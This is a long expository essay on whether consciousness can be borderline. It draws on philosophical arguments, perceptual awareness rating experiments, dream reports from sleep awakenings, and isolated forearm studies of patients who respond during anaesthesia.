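The second response has two versions. In *Borderline consciousness, phenomenal consciousness, and artificial consciousness*, Chin (2015) mentions a theory on which every vague word has a precise boundary that we can never know. On that theory, an exact number of hairs separates bald people from everyone else, and "conscious" could have the same kind of boundary. The other version applies only to consciousness. It holds that there is a sharp line in nature between conscious and unconscious, though not between bald and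 not bald, but that our instruments can't detect it. Many people probably have something like this second version in mind. Chin points out that we expect science to discover whether octopuses have experience, but not how many hairs a man needs to avoid being bald.

One objection is that a borderline zone replaces one sharp line with two, at steps 240 and 280. Defenders of the zone can reply that its edges are vague too, as they are for baldness. They also need a logic that avoids a sharp last step. One proposal, supervaluationism, is to consider every acceptable way of making "conscious" precise. One way might put the last step at 251 and another at 263. "There is a last step" is true on all of them, but "the last step is 263" is true only on some, so it is neither definitely true nor definitely false. Philosophers disagree about whether this works, for "bald" as well as for "conscious".

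### The case against a borderline zone

Carruthers points out that it is definitely like something to hear a mumble, but this applies only to the steps at which the woman still hears one. Similarly, a man with thin hair all over his head is definitely not bald, but someone with less hair could still be a borderline case.

For later steps, Carruthers can appeal to his view that broadcasting in the human brain is all-or-nothing. But his denial that there is a fact about animal experience also rests on how we acquire the concept of experience. He argues that each of us learns it from our own case, and that nothing in the concept determines how to apply it to minds that only partly resemble ours. We could draw a boundary only by stipulation. In a reply to a reader, he extends this argument to some adults with brain damage.

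Deep sedation might put the woman in the same position. If propofol impairs the systems that normally receive a broadcast, such as those for reasoning and report, her mind at step 260 only partly resembles her waking mind. By Carruthers's reasoning, there might then be no fact about whether she has experience.

Simon, in *Vagueness and Zombies*, accepts that experience can be dim but denies that it can be borderline, and his argument would apply at every step. It runs roughly as follows:

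1. Every borderline case has some description that shows competent speakers why it is borderline. In a roomful of European men, "5 feet 10" shows why someone is a borderline case of "tall". Just calling him "borderline tall" doesn't.
2. No physical description can do this for experience. Whatever we learn about the woman's brain at step 260, we can coherently imagine a creature with exactly that brain and no experience, which philosophers call a zombie. So the description can't show that she is borderline rather than definitely unconscious.
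3. Descriptions of how things seem to her can't do it either. "Gradually falling asleep" is consistent with a sharp boundary that she fails to notice.
4. So there are no borderline cases of experience.

Simon allows one exception. Some philosophers think that physical things have intrinsic natures that physics doesn't describe, and that these natures explain experience. If they are right, we might one day have concepts that let us describe a borderline case.

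Michael Antony reaches a similar conclusion in *Are our concepts conscious state and conscious creature vague?* (2008). He argues that to conceive of borderline cases, we must be able to conceive of a series in which some ingredient of the concept gradually changes, as the amount of hair does between a full head and a bald one. He denies that physical ingredients belong to the concept of experience, because people share that concept even when they disagree about whether the mind is physical. On his view, then, the propofol chain isn't such a series, although it looks like one. He argues that the ingredients that do belong to the concept, such as having a point of view, guarantee experience, so they can't be present in the cases without it.

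Michael Tye used to think that consciousness was vague, as Schwitzgebel recounts in *Michael Tye on Vagueness about Consciousness* (2021), but he has changed his mind. One of his examples was a listener who hears quieter and quieter sounds through headphones until she can't tell whether she has heard anything. He now says that she is conscious of hearing throughout, and at the end hears silence. That may be right about the headphones, but it doesn't apply to propofol, because the woman given the drug isn't hearing silence at step 400.

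David Papineau explains Tye's new position in a review of Tye's book *Vagueness and the Evolution of Consciousness* for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. Tye thinks that experience must be sharp, because we can't conceive of a borderline case, but that the brain processes behind it are vague. He tries to reconcile these claims by supposing that the smallest parts of matter have a very basic kind of consciousness. On his view, a whole brain state acquires this consciousness only if the state represents something and is "poised" to guide action and deliberation.

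This doesn't seem to solve the problem. Propofol presumably leaves the woman's particles as conscious as before, while her brain states gradually become less able to guide anything. If the basic consciousness stops passing to her brain states at one exact step, Papineau objects that this step is as arbitrary as any other sharp boundary. If it is vague when this happens, she can be a borderline case after all.

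### Schwitzgebel's argument by elimination

Schwitzgebel starts from four options: nothing is conscious, everything is, there is a sharp line between the conscious and the rest, or there are borderline cases. He finds the first two hard to believe and argues that accepting either probably wouldn't avoid the choice between the last two. Someone who thinks every electron is conscious still has to decide which collections of electrons are, unless she thinks every scattered group of particles has its own experience. Someone who thinks experience is an illusion still needs a word for whatever distinguishes a felt pain from unconscious processing, and can ask whether that word is vague.

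The remaining possibilities are a sharp line or borderline cases. Schwitzgebel doubts that there is a sharp line because most scientific theories explain experience by something that comes in degrees. For example, if experience requires information to be widely available in the brain, that availability can vary in how wide it is, which systems it reaches and how long it lasts. None of these theories gives a reason for experience to stop at 2.61 micrograms rather than 2.58.

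A defender of sharp boundaries might reply that gradual causes can have sudden effects, as when cooling water freezes. Schwitzgebel points out that even freezing takes time. If experience must stop without spending even a millisecond in an intermediate state, its boundary is sharper than those of the ordinary brain processes that are supposed to explain it.

Freezing also changes many of water's properties together, so you can suddenly cut it into blocks or rest a coin on it. If experience ended like this, we would expect memory, attention and brain activity to change abruptly at the same time. Schwitzgebel reads the research on anaesthesia as showing that abrupt changes are common but that brain networks don't always change together. If experience stopped suddenly while little else changed, as his opponent could say, it would hardly depend on the brain processes that supposedly produce it,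 and it would hardly affect what the woman does.

Another reply is that only a tiny amount of experience disappears at the last step. Schwitzgebel calls this the luminous penny view, because having one penny is definitely different from having no money, but the difference hardly matters in practice. In *An Argument for the Existence of Borderline Cases of Consciousness* (2021), he illustrates it with the philosopher Charles Siewert's image of a visual field that shrinks to a grey dot and then goes out.

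He objects that it would be odd for a lizard, which has complex vision, to have only a grey dot of experience. Such a tiny experience seems less odd for the woman on the trolley, who has already lost the words and the feel of the rail and might well lose the murmur last. But hearing the murmur also depends on brain activity that comes in degrees, and we can ask exactly how much of that activity it needs. A tiny last experience would make the sharp boundary harder to notice, but it wouldn't explain why there should be one.

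Schwitzgebel concludes only that there are probably some borderline cases of consciousness somewhere, while his opponents have to say there are none at all. He could be right even if most patients lost consciousness abruptly. But his argument doesn't show that any particular patient is ever a borderline case.

### Why nobody can imagine a borderline case

Much of the appeal of the case against borderline states comes from how hard they are to imagine. People who try might picture a grey haze or a distant murmur, but these are experiences, and if they take away the haze and the murmur, they are imagining no experience.

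Schwitzgebel thinks the attempt to imagine a borderline state was bound to fail, because imagining what a state is like means imagining one that is definitely like something, and a borderline state isn't. He compares this to looking for borderline bald men through a filter that shows only definitely bald ones. The filter would hide any borderline cases, so failing to see them is no evidence that they don't exist. We can understand borderline states without imagining them from the inside, just as we can understand the square root of −1 even though no set of pebbles could have that number.

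Drawing on Nagel's account of imagination, Papineau adds that if imagining an experience from the inside means putting yourself in a state that resembles it, then imagining a borderline experience would put you in a state that was only borderline conscious. You could hardly offer that state as a clear example. He thinks we can also imagine experiences from the outside, for instance by thinking about a brain state that can only partly guide action. If experience consists in such brain states, we have conceived of a borderline case.

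According to Papineau, Geoffrey Hall's *Is Consciousness Vague?* (2022) explores how vagueness in consciousness might spread to our knowledge of it and prevent us from definitely knowing about borderline cases. For example, the woman can know that she is having an experience only if she is having one. So if there is no fact about whether she has experience at step 260, it can't be definitely true that she knows she has it. If vagueness spreads like this, we have less reason to accept Simon's premise that every borderline case has a description that makes its status clear.

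Schwitzgebel also replies more generally to Antony and Simon that a concept can pick out something real even if the people using it don't know where its boundaries lie. He suggests that people in 1500 might have thought that gold shaded gradually into lead and that everything was either alive or not. It turned out, roughly, that gold is sharply distinct from lead and that life has borderline cases.

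Another objection doesn't depend on imagination. One man who is definitely not bald can be closer to baldness than another, but it is less clear that one definite experience can be closer than another to being no experience at all. Schwitzgebel replies that cars, buses and bicycles all seem equally clear cases of vehicles, even though a motor home without its wheels is a borderline case. Alternatively, fainter and less widely available experiences may really be closer to the border. That seems plausible for a patient losing consciousness under anaesthesia, but it brings back the question of whether a fainter experience is less of an experience.

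These replies remove an objection to borderline states, but they don't give us a reason to believe such states exist. If we would fail to imagine them whether or not they existed, our failure isn't evidence either way.

### Experience as a cluster of abilities

Godfrey-Smith (2021), in *Gradualism and the Evolution of Experience*, wants to move away from asking whether a creature is simply conscious or not. Nervous systems evolved gradually, so if experience is physical, it probably evolved gradually too, with stages at which it was only partly present. He thinks this sounds impossible mainly because phrases like "the lights are on" and Nagel's "there is something it is like" make experience sound all-or-nothing. But Nagel's phrase just means that some creatures experience their lives, and they might do so to different extents.

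Godfrey-Smith compares experience to life. Viruses have some of the capacities of living things and lack others. Once we know which, it doesn't matter much whether we call them alive. Experience might similarly depend on a cluster of abilities, including sensing, acting and combining information into a single point of view. He is writing about animals, but one can extend the idea to anaesthesia. Propofol might remove some of these abilities at lower concentrations than others, so by step 260 the woman might have had only part of the cluster.

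The comparison is less convincing when we think about surgery. Once we know what a virus can and can't do, there seems to be nothing left to ask about whether it is alive. But if we knew everything the woman's brain could do at step 260, we would still want to know whether the incision would hurt.

Papineau suggests that people once felt the same way about life. Many nineteenth-century thinkers would have said that a thing either has a vital force or doesn't, and our belief that experience is sharp may rest on a similar mistake. Tye replies that we could give up the vital force without absurdity, but we can't accept that nobody has ever felt anything. Papineau says we needn't accept that. We would only have to stop thinking of experience as an extra, non-physical ingredient. (Antony argues in *Vagueness and the Metaphysics of Consciousness* that if experience really is sharp, many standard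 theories of it are false, including some non-physical ones.)

There might also be no fact about whether the woman is conscious because "conscious" doesn't pick out a single property. Papineau has defended this view in other work, which Schwitzgebel discusses. A community with a word for whale oil might come across a petroleum product that looks and works the same, and their earlier use of the word may not settle whether it applies. Similarly, at step 260, sounds might still produce feedback loops in the woman's auditory cortex but no longer reach the rest of her brain. If producing these loops and reaching the rest of the brain normally go together, our word "conscious" might never have referred specifically to either.

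Chin thinks that if the word "conscious" is indeterminate, scientists can legitimately choose a more precise meaning, and different groups can choose different meanings. This could help them compare their results, but it wouldn't reassure a patient who asks whether she will feel the operation. Schwitzgebel doubts that the word is indeterminate, because he thinks it refers to an obvious property that all our experiences share.

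### Looking for a real case

Schwitzgebel lists going into and out of anaesthesia among the likely places to find borderline states, but he doesn't commit himself to any item on the list. A borderline state would be hard to confirm because several other states would look much the same.

Suppose that at step 260 a nurse says the word "river", and the woman later says that she might have heard something. She may have been in a borderline state, but she may instead have had an experience that was faint, lasted a fraction of a second, or flickered on and off. She may also have heard the word clearly and then mostly forgotten it.

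Precise timing could help detect flickering. Nobody has a brain measure that reads 1 during definite experience and 0 when there is none. If researchers had one, an average of 0.4 over ten seconds could come from a steady intermediate state, or from four seconds of experience and six seconds without any. If they took readings every tenth of a second and found only ones and zeros, the person was flickering. Readings that all stayed near 0.4 would rule out flickering on that timescale, but not faster flickering.

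Telling a borderline state from a faint one is much harder, because a steady 0.4 could indicate either. Asking the woman wouldn't settle it. If she accurately remembers a murmur, she had an experience, and if she remembers nothing, she may have forgotten. Schwitzgebel thinks that nobody can remember what a borderline state was like, for the same reason that nobody can imagine it, so a patient couldn't describe one after waking.

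Experiments on perception have the same difficulty. People usually see an image that appears for 200 milliseconds before another image masks it, and usually don't see one that appears for only 30. In between, they are often unsure. Schwitzgebel suggests that people might be borderline conscious of an image if they can report it when prompted in some ways but not in others, provided that experience is closely tied to the ability to report. Researchers could look for the same pattern in sedated patients, but if experience isn't closely tied to the ability to report, they would only find borderline cases of that ability.

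The best evidence would therefore have to rely on a theory of consciousness. Schwitzgebel gives an example using global workspace theory. Suppose we knew the theory was true, that information in a workspace of size X was definitely conscious, that information in one of size X − 1000 definitely wasn't, and that there was no sudden jump in between. We could point to workspaces of size X − 360 or X − 742 as likely borderline cases. If propofol slowly shrank the woman's workspace through those sizes, she would be a real example of such a case. But if her memory, attention and responses always collapsed together at one particular size, that would be evidence for a sharp boundary, at least under propofol.

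Researchers would do better to look for borderline cases in volunteers kept at a steady, light concentration of anaesthetic, which gives time to test several abilities and see whether they fail together. During an ordinary induction of anaesthesia, a patient might pass through the whole borderline zone in seconds.

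## Reports of faint experience in waking, drowsiness and sleep

Alert people also have faint experiences, and they are much easier to question than a patient on a hospital trolley. Psychologists have questioned them about these experiences since the late nineteenth century. Jimenez, Prieto and colleagues (2024), in *Consciousness Under the Spotlight*, describe an early experiment by Boris Sidis, who showed people cards with a letter or digit from too far away to read. They said they could see only a faint, blurred spot. But when Sidis made them guess, they did better than chance at telling letters from digits, and even at naming the character. They had taken in more than they thought they had seen, so it isn't obvious what they meant by "faint".

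### Rating a glimpse

In 2004 Thomas Ramsøy and Morten Overgaard tried to make such reports more precise. They flashed coloured triangles, circles and squares on a screen for between 16 and 192 milliseconds, and followed each with a second image to mask it. Participants reported the shape, colour and position they had seen, and how clear each of these was. Unusually, they had to invent their own scale for clarity, with anywhere from two to a hundred steps. Some started with six steps but couldn't tell them all apart.

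The main experiment had only five participants, and they all settled on four steps, as the people in the pilot had. The result is the Perceptual Awareness Scale, now one of the most widely used measures in the field. Overgaard and Sandberg (2021), in *The Perceptual Awareness Scale*, define the steps roughly like this:

- No experience: not even a feeling that something might have appeared.
- Brief glimpse: a feeling that something was there, but no idea what.
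- Almost clear experience: a blurry experience, with some idea of what it was.
- Clear experience: seeing the whole thing without difficulty.

Most beginners confuse the first two steps. They are used to saying they saw nothing when they can't tell what they saw, and they need training to stop. If the only choices are "seen" and "not seen", people often guess correctly about pictures they say they didn't see, which looks like unconscious perception. On the four-step scale, people usually guess no better than chance when they choose "no experience", and do better when they report a glimpse.

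The same may be true of blindsight, the standard example of information without experience. In *Seeing without Seeing?* (2008), Overgaard and colleagues gave the scale to a blindsight patient who reported seeing nothing in the upper right part of the visual field. They concluded that the patient's correct guesses depended on vague vision rather than unconscious vision. Another research group later found the same in a second patient. So a drowsy patient who says she felt nothing might only mean that she felt nothing she could identify.

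The number of steps has no special significance. In a later study with shapes shown for 33 to 100 milliseconds, pilot participants had trouble separating glimpses from almost clear experiences. They used each of these ratings on only about one trial in six, and each of the other two on one in three, so the researchers merged the two middle steps. There is also no evidence that the steps are equally far apart. A move from "glimpse" to "almost clear" could be a much bigger change than one from "almost clear" to "clear".

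### All or nothing in the attentional blink

Also in 2004, Claire Sergent and Stanislas Dehaene reported almost the opposite result using the attentional blink. In this effect, people looking for two targets in a rapid stream of items often miss the second if it comes a fraction of a second after the first, apparently because the first is still taking up their attention.

In *Is Consciousness a Gradual Phenomenon?*, Sergent and Dehaene asked participants to rate how visible the target words were on a 21-position scale, labelled only at the ends as "not seen" and "maximal visibility". Participants used the scale in an all-or-none way. They either identified a word that fell within the attentional blink as well as they identified words outside it, or didn't detect it at all.

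Recordings of brain activity seemed to fit. In a lecture, Dehaene (2026) described the timing of brain responses in a 2005 experiment of this kind. Early visual responses, at 96 and 180 milliseconds, were the same whether or not people saw the word. Responses to seen and unseen words suddenly diverged at around 270 milliseconds, and the difference became all-or-none in later waves, at about 436 and 576 milliseconds. This pattern would be expected if a stimulus reaches experience by igniting a global workspace.

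Overgaard and Sandberg point out that in the same experiment, the late waves were absent whenever people gave a rating of 10 or lower. People still gave different ratings within that range, and an earlier wave varied with those ratings. If experience begins only with the late waves, these participants were rating the clarity of words they hadn't experienced.

The two sets of ratings needn't conflict, because the experiments weaken perception in different ways. Ramsøy and Overgaard showed their shapes so briefly that only a weak signal could reach the brain. In the attentional blink, the word would be easy to see if the person were attending to it. Perhaps weak signals produce intermediate experiences and lapses of attention produce gaps. Drowsiness could plausibly both weaken signals and disrupt attention, so we can't predict from either experiment which pattern a drowsy person would show.

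### Three readings of a faint report

Suppose a woman who is fully awake sees a square for 30 milliseconds and chooses "brief glimpse". Her answer could mean at least three things:

- Her experience was faint.
- She was unsure whether she had seen anything.
- She took in less information. For example, she saw a definite patch of something on the left, but not its shape or colour.

Only a faint experience could be evidence that consciousness itself comes in degrees, and even then a further argument would be needed. Uncertainty about an experience isn't evidence of this, because a person can be unsure about an experience of any strength. Someone who takes in less information is less conscious only in the sense that their experience has less content.

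### Was she only unsure?

Bayne, Hohwy and Owen suggest that people who give intermediate ratings are reporting their uncertainty. Overgaard and Sandberg reply that a person can be quite sure of having seen something vaguely, and that three of the four steps on the rating scale don't refer to certainty.

However, that isn't true of the scale's original wording, which *A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm* reprints. Three of the four steps referred to certainty. "No experience" included the feeling that all one's answers were mere guesses, "almost clear" included feeling almost certain of one's answer, and "clear" meant having no doubt about it. *Unconscious cognition without post hoc selection artifacts*, from January 2026, also criticises the original scale for partly measuring confidence.

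Overgaard and Sandberg have better evidence from an experiment with misleading feedback. Feedback based on participants' clarity ratings lowered both those ratings and participants' accuracy at the task, but feedback based on confidence ratings didn't reduce accuracy. This difference is hard to explain if the two ratings expressed the same judgement.

But clarity ratings are easy to shift. In *Criterion placement threatens the construct validity of neural measures of consciousness*, Fahrenfort, Johnson and colleagues (2025) had people watch a rapid stream of line patterns, in which a square sometimes appeared for 30 milliseconds, and then rate what they saw on the four-step scale. In one condition, participants heard an unpleasant tone and lost a little money if they chose "no experience" when there had been a square. In the other, they received the same penalty for reporting at least a glimpse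 when there had been no square.

The analysis separates two things that affect a report. One is sensitivity, or how well a person can tell a square from no square. The other is her criterion, or how much evidence she needs before she says she saw something. Let H be the share of trials with a square on which she reports at least a glimpse (hits), and F the share of trials without a square on which she does so (false alarms). If z converts each share into a position on a standard bell curve, then:

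- sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)
- criterion: c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

A higher c means she demands more evidence. The table gives the experiment's average values, and the hit and false-alarm rates that a person with exactly those values would have.

| Penalty for | d′ | c | Hits | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing a square | 1.29 | −0.59 | about 89% | about 48% |
| Reporting an absent square | 1.59 | 0.60 | about 58% | about 8% |

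Sensitivity changed only slightly, but the criterion moved a long way at every step of the scale. A typical person who lost money for misses would report at least a glimpse on nearly half the trials with no square. The penalties probably changed what people were willing to call a glimpse. It is possible, but much less likely, that they made people hallucinate squares. In a survey at a consciousness conference, roughly two thirds of respondents said they didn't think payoffs of this kind change what people consciously perceive.

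Sandberg and Overgaard (2025), in *Comment on ‘Criterion placement threatens the construct validity of neural measures’*, object that punishment can distort any psychological test. For example, people fined for every extraverted answer on a personality questionnaire would look introverted. Sandberg and Overgaard also object to the instructions, one of which made the answer depend on certainty: "Only press 0 if you are 100% convinced that no square appeared". In *Response to comment on ‘Criterion placement threatens the construct validity’*, Fahrenfort and his colleagues deny that their penalties were too radical compared with the natural variation between experiments.

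The complaint about the instructions is fair, so the experiment doesn't show how unstable the ratings are when researchers use the scale as its inventors recommend. But nobody uses it that way at a bedside. A patient may say "nothing" because she doesn't want to be a nuisance, or "something" because she is afraid of getting too little anaesthetic. Sleepiness might also change how much evidence she needs before she bothers to answer. Researchers can check for this by including trials with no stimulus. If a drowsy volunteer reports fewer faint tones and also fewer tones that weren't played, she probably needs more evidence before she reports one, and her hearing may be no worse.

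### Had she taken in less?

According to the partial awareness hypothesis, we experience each level of a stimulus either fully or not at all, and a vague experience is one in which some levels are missing. For example, you might clearly see that something is on the left but have no experience of what it is. The hypothesis would fit the case of the woman on the trolley, who still hears that people are talking but can't make out the words.

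Overgaard and Sandberg discuss a 2021 study by Kim and Chong that extends the idea to coarse and fine detail. Participants saw a pattern of broad stripes and a pattern of narrow ones superimposed. As Kim and Chong made the patterns harder to see, participants stopped reporting the narrow stripes sooner than the broad ones. A "brief glimpse" might therefore be a fully definite experience of a coarse outline.

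Overgaard and Sandberg aren't convinced that a glimpse is just the coarse information. The brain processes coarse information quickly, so it would be odd for people to take longer to report a glimpse than a clear experience, as they do. Overgaard and Sandberg also mention studies in which people gave graded ratings to simple striped patterns, which offer less that could be seen only in part.

Overgaard and Sandberg put more weight on an experiment with eight objects in a ring of boxes. The objects vanished, one box turned red, and participants had to choose which of two objects had been in it, shown either as pictures or as words. If people had kept only fragments of the object, such as a curved edge, pictures should have helped them more than words, because a fragment can match part of a picture but not the word "teapot". People did equally well with both. Overgaard and Sandberg take this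 to mean that a vague experience is a degraded version of the whole object.

They accept that the evidence so far isn't conclusive, but they think the burden of proof is on anyone who denies that experience is graded, because participants describe it as graded. This seems too quick, because participants report that their experience was unclear without saying whether the experience itself was unclear or whether it was an experience of something unclear.

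### Faint contents and faint consciousness

Michel develops this objection in *The Mismeasure of Consciousness*. A thermometer is useful because we have good reason to think the height of the mercury varies with temperature. If it varied with distance from the Eiffel Tower instead, even a careful reading would tell us nothing about temperature. Michel thinks clarity ratings have a similar problem. They may be quite accurate reports of how intense and precise the contents of an experience are, but that doesn't make them measurements of how conscious the person is of those contents.

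He says that confusing the two commits the "phenomenological fallacy", the mistake of giving an experience the properties of its object, such as thinking that the experience of seeing green wallpaper is itself green. *Unconscious categorization of sub-millisecond complex images* draws a similar conclusion about experiments, arguing that current methods can't distinguish graded awareness from all-or-none awareness of graded contents. It therefore rejects some researchers' proposal that a gradual rise in ratings as the stimulus gets stronger would show that consciousness is graded, and that a sudden jump would show that it is all-or-none.

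Overgaard and Sandberg answer with the example of seeing a person far away. You may be strongly aware of her although her face is a blur. On a higher-order theory, this is a strong awareness of a weak perception, which is the distinction Michel needs. But they think we can describe the case without that distinction. Her position, her outline and perhaps the colour of her clothes are clear and stable, while the details of her face are missing. If an experience consists of perceptual qualities like these, it has no separate strength of awareness that the ratings could fail to measure.

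*No validity without a theory* (2021) argues that Michel's objection holds only under certain theoretical assumptions, which supporters of the scale probably don't share. That seems right, but the reply also depends on a theory, so the ratings alone still don't show that consciousness comes in degrees. A "brief glimpse" could be a smaller amount of consciousness on a theory that builds experience out of perceptual qualities, or full consciousness of very little on a higher-order theory, and participants would give the same ratings in either case.

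### Falling asleep

The woman in these experiments stays alert while her view of one picture gets worse. When someone falls asleep, many things change at once, and not all in the same direction.

A passenger on a night train might be planning what to buy the next day when the list turns into a picture of the shop, and then she is walking through it. She no longer decides what comes next, has lost track of the train, and couldn't say whether two minutes have passed or ten. When her friend asks her something, she doesn't answer. But the shelves may be brighter and more detailed than anything in her mind while she was planning.

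She is clearly less awake than she was. She has less control over her thoughts, is less aware of where she is and will probably remember less. But if asked, she might rate her imagery as clearer than before. Jonkisz, Wierzchoń and Binder (2017), in *Four-Dimensional Graded Consciousness*, might say that the quality of her experience may rise while its usefulness for action falls.

So "barely conscious" may describe someone whose thoughts fade out, but not someone who has stopped answering because she is absorbed in an imagined scene in a shop.

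An observer can record the electrical activity of the passenger's brain and note when she stops responding, but he can learn what she was experiencing only by waking her and asking.

### What people say when woken

People sometimes report dreaming when woken from non-REM sleep, which textbooks have often described as dreamless. Nilsen and colleagues report that, across studies, 20 to 70 per cent of these awakenings produce an immediate report of dreaming, even when researchers exclude the lightest stage. They suggest that much of this variation may come from the methods, since researchers differ in how long they wait before asking and how they word the question. People also differ in how readily they remember dreams.

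These figures aren't the share of sleepers who were dreaming. Some people will have dreamt and forgotten, and some may invent a dream, since Nilsen and colleagues note that people often confabulate just after waking. Let p be the true share of awakenings that interrupt a dream, m the chance that the person remembers it, and f the chance that someone who wasn't dreaming reports a dream anyway. The share of awakenings with a report is then:

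R = p × m + (1 − p) × f

Suppose that R is 40 per cent. If people remember every dream and invent none, 40 per cent of the awakenings interrupted a dream. If they forget half their dreams and invent none, the true figure is 80 per cent. If they remember every dream but also invent one in a quarter of the dreamless awakenings, it is 20 per cent. These values of m and f are illustrative. Nobody knows the real ones, and they could easily differ between light and deep sleep. A fall in dream reports during deep sleep could therefore mean less experience, worse memory or both.

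Nilsen and colleagues think that anyone who explains the reports away as confabulation has to prove it. That is reasonable when a sleeper gives a long and detailed report straight after waking, but less reasonable when she says only that she might have experienced something.

### White dreams

People sometimes wake up sure that they were experiencing something but unable to say what. Sleep researchers call this a white dream. It might be an ordinary dream that the person has forgotten, apart from the fact that she had it. Or the dream might have had little content to begin with, and she remembers it quite accurately.

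Forgetting is the more familiar explanation. Most of us have woken from a dream and lost the plot within a minute, while still knowing that there was one. But the experience may instead have had little content to begin with. In the waking experiments, people report a "brief glimpse" when they saw something but have no idea what. They report it moments after the picture has gone, when they have had little time to forget. If alert people can have experiences with so little content, sleepers presumably can too.

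The two explanations make somewhat different predictions. If white dreams are forgotten dreams, people should report fewer of them when asked immediately, and a hint such as "Was there anyone with you?" should sometimes bring the details back. If they are degraded experiences, asking sooner should make little difference, and there would be no details for a hint to recover. Neither test is conclusive, because a dream might be forgotten in the second or two it takes to wake up, and a hint can lead people to report someone who wasn't in the dream.

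A sleeper might also say "something, but I don't know what" because it feels like a safer answer than "nothing". This is the problem of the criterion again, and it is worse here than in the experiment with squares, where the researchers knew which trials had no square and could count false alarms. Sleep researchers can't do this because they can't arrange a stretch of sleep that definitely contains no experience.

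There is probably more than one kind of white dream. Even if some are degraded experiences, Michel's question still applies, because an experience with almost no content might still be fully an experience. Nilsen and colleagues say it is unclear whether a less vivid experience is a less conscious one.

### Sleep without dreams

"Dreamless sleep" could still include experience if the term just means sleep without dreams. A dream usually has some sort of scene, but a sleeper with no scene might still feel warm or uneasy, or have a bare sense of being there. Nilsen and colleagues warn that if scientists classify deep sleep as unconscious in advance, they may miss the chance to study "other kinds" of experience that occur in it.

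The wording of the question matters here. Asked whether they had been dreaming, a woman who had felt only warmth and a woman who had felt nothing would both truthfully answer "no". "Did you experience anything at all?" is a better question, though it also invites vaguer answers.

The evidence for this kind of experience will always be hard to interpret. If a woman wakes and says she had a sense of lying in the dark, she may have felt it while asleep, or she may be describing the moment she woke. Nobody can report an absence of experience while it is happening, and people who say afterwards that there was nothing may just have forgotten.

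Nilsen and colleagues propose that researchers stop calling such states unconscious and instead describe what they can establish, such as whether the person responds, what she reports on waking and how quickly the report fades. This avoids a claim that nobody can currently support. It also leaves open whether people experience anything in the deepest sleep, which is what most people who ask about deep sleep want to know.

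### The drowsy witness

Two further problems affect all testimony about drowsiness. First, questions tend to wake people up. If a researcher asks the passenger how clear her thoughts are, she has to understand the question, recall the last few moments and find words to describe them. By then she is more alert than she was, and her answer describes a state that has just ended. If she is too drowsy for the question to rouse her, she doesn't answer.

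The second problem is that the person judging the experience is herself impaired. An alert participant who rates a faint square can think clearly even though she sees the square poorly. A drowsy person may experience everything faintly, remember it poorly and misjudge both the experience and the memory. When she says her thoughts were "sort of dim", she might be right, or she might just be describing them poorly.

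Even alert people need a lot of help to use the four-step scale properly. Overgaard and Sandberg recommend at least 40 practice trials, and suggest interrupting participants to ask why they chose a rating and what it means. Without this help, people go back to calling a glimpse "nothing". Someone half asleep would probably not manage the distinction any better. Researchers can train volunteers before they get sleepy, but can't ensure that they remember the training when they give their ratings.

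The most trustworthy reports contain details that someone else can check. Suppose a researcher quietly plays the sound of running water while the passenger sleeps, then wakes her, and she says there was a river in the shop. If she reported water much more often after this sound than after others, that would be good evidence that the sound had got into her dreams, but it wouldn't show how vivid the river was.

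## Patients who respond during surgery and remember nothing

Researchers can wake a sleeper and ask what she was experiencing. They can't do that with a patient in the middle of an operation, and if she has had a muscle relaxant, she can't volunteer anything either. In 1977 the anaesthetist Michael Tunstall published a way for such patients to answer while the operation is going on. He devised it for women having caesarean sections, and it became known as the isolated forearm technique. It works like this:

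1. The anaesthetist puts a cuff around the patient's upper arm and sends her to sleep.
2. Before giving the muscle relaxant, the anaesthetist inflates the cuff to above the patient's systolic blood pressure, so that no blood can get into the forearm.
3. The muscle relaxant goes into a vein in the other arm and paralyses everything except the isolated forearm.
4. Someone takes the patient's free hand and says "squeeze my hand". If she does, they may add "squeeze my hand twice if you are experiencing pain".
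5. If she responds, the anaesthetist deepens the anaesthesia.

The cuff needn't stay tight for the whole operation. Pandit (2025), in *Movements During Intended General Anesthesia and Psychologically Traumatic Accidental Awareness*, explains that the anaesthetist can deflate it once the relaxant has bound to the muscles elsewhere and any unbound drug has left the blood. The anaesthetist then uses a nerve stimulator to confirm that the forearm muscles still work while the rest of the body is paralysed.

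### How many patients respond

Linassi, Zanatta and colleagues (2018), in *Isolated forearm technique*, pooled 22 studies of adults. They counted a patient as responding if she moved when told to or moved unprompted in a way that showed she wanted to communicate. Random and reflex movements didn't count. Of 1,131 patients, 393 (34.8 per cent) responded during the induction or maintenance of anaesthesia.

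The one-in-three figure is not a reliable estimate of a patient's chance of being awake for part of an operation, because the results varied widely between studies. In one trial of major gynaecological surgery none of 68 patients responded, and in another all 12 did. Two anaesthetists who didn't know the results judged 16 of the 34 drug regimens to be light. Only seven of the studies were randomised trials, and Linassi and colleagues rate the overall quality as low.

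Almost a quarter of the patients came from a single study with a much lower rate. Sanders and colleagues (2017), in *Incidence of Connected Consciousness after Tracheal Intubation*, recruited 260 adults at six sites to find out what happens in routine practice. They gave the command just after the anaesthetist had put a breathing tube down the patient's throat (intubation). Twelve patients responded, or 4.6 per cent. Without this study, the pooled figure would rise to 44 per cent.

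The patients who responded were 39 on average, compared with 51 for the rest, so the next study concentrated on younger people. The University of Sydney's *During general anaesthesia, 1 in 10 people may be 'conscious' following intubation* (2022) describes this study, which Richard Lennertz led at ten hospitals in six countries. It included 338 patients aged 18 to 40. After intubation, 37 of them (11 per cent) responded, including 13 per cent of the women and 6 per cent of the men.

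Some of these patients had probably just begun to wake up. An anaesthetist may give a single dose of a drug to make the patient unconscious, followed by a muscle relaxant, and the first drug can wear off before the breathing tube is in. In Lennertz's study, patients who received anaesthetic continuously up to that point had less than half the odds of responding.

### What a squeeze shows

A hand can twitch for many reasons, so Lennertz's team also gave patients nonsense statements. Thirteen patients moved after the command but not after the nonsense, and four did the reverse. If the words made no difference, a split at least that uneven would happen about 5 per cent of the time. So the words probably mattered, but the evidence is modest, and some of the movements may not have been obedience. But a groggy patient who expects instructions might squeeze whenever she hears a voice, even if she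 doesn't understand what it says.

The question about pain is more informative, because the right answer depends on how the patient feels. Five of the twelve responders in Sanders's study signalled pain, as did about half of those in Lennertz's. Many didn't, which is some evidence that they weren't squeezing indiscriminately, although a patient could also have lost consciousness again before the second question.

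On the American Society of Anesthesiologists' scale, a patient under general anaesthesia cannot be roused, and one who responds purposefully to speech is moderately sedated. A woman who squeezes on command would therefore count as moderately sedated if staff looked at her isolated hand, but as under general anaesthesia if they looked at the rest of her body.

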